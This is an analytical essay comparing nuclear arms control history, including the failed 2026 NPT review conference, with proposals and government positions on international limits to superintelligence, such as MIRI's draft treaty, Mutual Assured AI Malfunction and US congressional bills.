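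Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why rivals could agree to such limits. Once a country is sure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, another bomb adds little to its safety. A country that needs 200 warheads to retaliate, and expects one in ten to survive the attack, needs 2,000 in total, and another thousand would be mostly a waste of money. If its rival then cuts its arsenal, more than one in ten would survive, so both countries can safely cut further. This reasoning and the end of the Cold War helped bring the world's stock of warheads down by more than 80 per cent from its peak.

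Nuclear arms control doesn't show whether the leading powers would give up their last few hundred warheads, because those are the ones that deter an attack. Beyond that number, more warheads add little security. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point where more capability adds little security. If a somewhat better model always brings a large advantage, neither rival can safely stop.

### The quarrel over Article VI

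Article VI of the NPT commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The United States and Russia can cite tens of thousands of dismantled warheads as evidence that they have taken this commitment seriously. Countries without the bomb object that every arsenal is being modernised and that there is no plan to reach zero. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that members must bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them.

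The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had the most leverage in 1995, when its initial term ended. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises that included a full test ban. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a separate treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

In May 2026 a conference to review the NPT failed after four weeks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text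 up for adoption.

The 2015 conference had also failed, over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, as had the 2022 conference, over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks the conferences repeatedly deadlock over single regional issues and should not focus on them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

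The drafts support Chatham House on this point. By the last day negotiators had removed the call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START. Even if the two sides had agreed on the sentence about Iran, the conference would have approved a text with very few demands on the largest nuclear powers.

The treaty remains in force without an agreed text, so the failure doesn't free anyone to build a bomb. But Viet had warned that the treaty could lose its credibility after another failure. Governments that feel cheated over Article VI could gradually become less willing to accept stricter inspections or to punish violators.

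### Whether a great power has ever given up something it needed

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious objection to any treaty on advanced AI and is worth testing.

| Possible counterexample | What the powers gave up | Why Emery-Xu and colleagues reject it |
|---|---|---|
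| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing and keeping biological weapons | Nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and germs might harm the user's own side |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | Few thought it useful, and the treaty did not forbid development |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide defence against missiles | It hardly worked, and the United States left once it looked more promising |

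The missile-defence treaty is the hardest of these to dismiss. It first allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, and later one. It also forbade developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment. Both governments gave up research their generals wanted. They also left their cities open to attack, because each feared that a shield would push the other to build more missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

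Even so, the case supports the claim more than it undermines it, because each country had a substitute in its own missiles, which could still deter an attack. The end of nuclear testing fits the pattern too, because the five powers had results from many earlier explosions and could use computer simulations to maintain their warheads.

The claim is also hard to refute, because if the powers abandon a weapon, a sceptic can nearly always say afterwards that it wasn't very powerful or that something else served the same purpose. There have been only a few great powers and a few dozen relevant treaties, so the absence of a clear exception is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, it justifies doubting any plan that relies on governments giving up a decisive advantage out of goodwill.

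Much then depends on whether governments believe they could control superintelligence. If they see it as a weapon they could control, history suggests that they will want it. If they think it would escape their control, it looks more like a biological weapon that infects the army that releases it. Ordinary AI could then be the substitute, because it would still run factories, analyse intelligence and guide weapons. Someone confident that superintelligence would be uncontrollable can therefore accept the historical pattern and still think a treaty is possible.

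Governments would also need to catch a cheat in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that detection and response together must take less time than the cheat needs to change the balance of power. With D for the months it takes to notice, R for the months it takes to respond, and B for the months the cheat needs, the condition is

D + R < B

Suppose a government needs six months to train a forbidden model. Inspectors notice after two months, and other governments need three more to agree on a response and carry it out, so they can stop the training before it finishes. If algorithms become three times more efficient, the same chips can train the model in two months. Inspectors still take two months to notice, and by then the model is complete.

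### What the AI proposals copy

Many plans for limiting advanced AI borrow from nuclear history. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a prohibition in October 2025. The following month, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider an international monopoly.

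| Proposal | Nuclear model | Whom it would bind | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | The IAEA | Any project above a set capability or compute | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mutual assured destruction | Rival great powers | Sabotage of the offender's project |
| Future of Life Institute | A moratorium on tests | Everyone | None specified |
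| MIRI's draft treaty | NPT safeguards, applied to great powers too | Members, led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions and, in the end, force |
| International monopoly | The Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Everyone outside the joint project | Any outside project is a violation |

OpenAI's leaders proposed an international AI agency with more power than the IAEA has. It could "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security", as quoted in the International Business Times article *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Such an agency would have to begin with the leading powers, which show the IAEA only the plants they choose and have never accepted such intrusion into their most important military technology. Altman and his colleagues did not propose stopping superintelligence because they thought that would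 take a "global surveillance regime" and might fail even then, as The Decoder reported. Their company also stood to profit from a system of permits.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect each great power to sabotage any other that seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope the threat alone would make every power hold back, so their strategy does not require a treaty between rivals. They combine this deterrence with nonproliferation measures to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states.

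Deterrence is much harder to arrange here than with nuclear weapons. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but one that wants to stop superintelligence has to act before its rival succeeds, relying on spies' guesses about how close the rival is. If it waits too long it loses, and if it acts too early it may start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary training run. Acting also gives the rival a reason to hide or bury its data centres, much as Israel's bombing of Osirak led Iraq to continue its nuclear work in secret.

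The Future of Life Institute's call, a sentence or two long, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A conditional moratorium like this is easier for people of different politics to sign than a detailed treaty, but it leaves out who would judge the consensus, what counts as development, and what would happen to a country that ignored it. In *Statement* (September 2026), the institute's Aguirre welcomed calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said that the situation needed practical solutions.

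MIRI's draft is the most specific. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, which about 100 H100 chips could perform in a year, and make owners move clusters of more than 16 such chips into monitored sites. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training, because better algorithms would soon undermine the limit on training runs.

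That ban is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors would have to monitor what people study as well as what machines do. The MIRI team thought its treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but accepted that governments lacked the political will. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that better verification methods would let governments allow a wider range of harmless AI work during a halt. They also want emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres and chips with built-in off switches, though they don't think these would be enough.

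An international monopoly would avoid some of this policing, since inspectors would only have to find large projects outside the joint one. But it would require the United States and China to hand over their best technology, something the Soviet Union and the United States would not do in 1946. It would also concentrate enormous power in whoever ran it. Ordinary nonproliferation requires less of the leaders, who keep what they have. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong record for powerful military technologies. But it leaves most countries dependent on a few and does not reduce the risk that a leader loses control of its own system.

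### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 23 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He encouraged each country to make its own rules. Three days later President Trump said that the United States would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, in remarks reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

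On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News as *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, had "robust" instead of "globalist". Only opposition to "globalist" rules would leave room for strong American laws. "Globalist" fits better with what Kratsios had told the Security Council.

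Trump's argument from leadership has a long history. In 1946 the United States, which was ahead, offered to share control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two agreed to limits later, once each could destroy the other. According to research that Hatz reviews, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the great powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The American lead is also short, about three months for the best public models.

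Congress could limit American companies without a treaty. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also pause work on any system that took at least 10^25 operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill calls for international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but it would bind Americans whether or not other countries followed.

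How long an American ban would delay superintelligence depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. Suppose that American companies would otherwise reach superintelligence in three years, and that Chinese companies are three months behind. If the Chinese companies kept the same pace after the ban, they would get there in three and a quarter years, a delay of three months. If they went half as fast, because they had fewer chips and no new American models to learn from, they would take six and a half years.

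The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, is much milder. It would require outside assessments of leading developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it could miss a company whose best models took fewer. Another bipartisan bill would require companies to keep a way to shut their systems down.

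None of these bills had become law by early December. The Democrats won both houses in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have helped introduce proposals to slow AI down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans think AI has developed "too fast", and that a new group called Irreplaceable is copying the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September, but it is voluntary.

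Other governments were more willing to negotiate. Britain plans to make AI standards central to its 2027 G20 presidency. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants governments to agree by then on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai. But The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador also called on countries to promote open-source models. Anyone can copy such a model, so that policy is close to the opposite of nonproliferation.

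The United States and China have agreed on a few small steps. In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also worked with a Chinese vice-premier on a channel for the two governments to warn each other of threats. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which limited no weapons but made accidents less dangerous.

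After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise was not in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered its launch.
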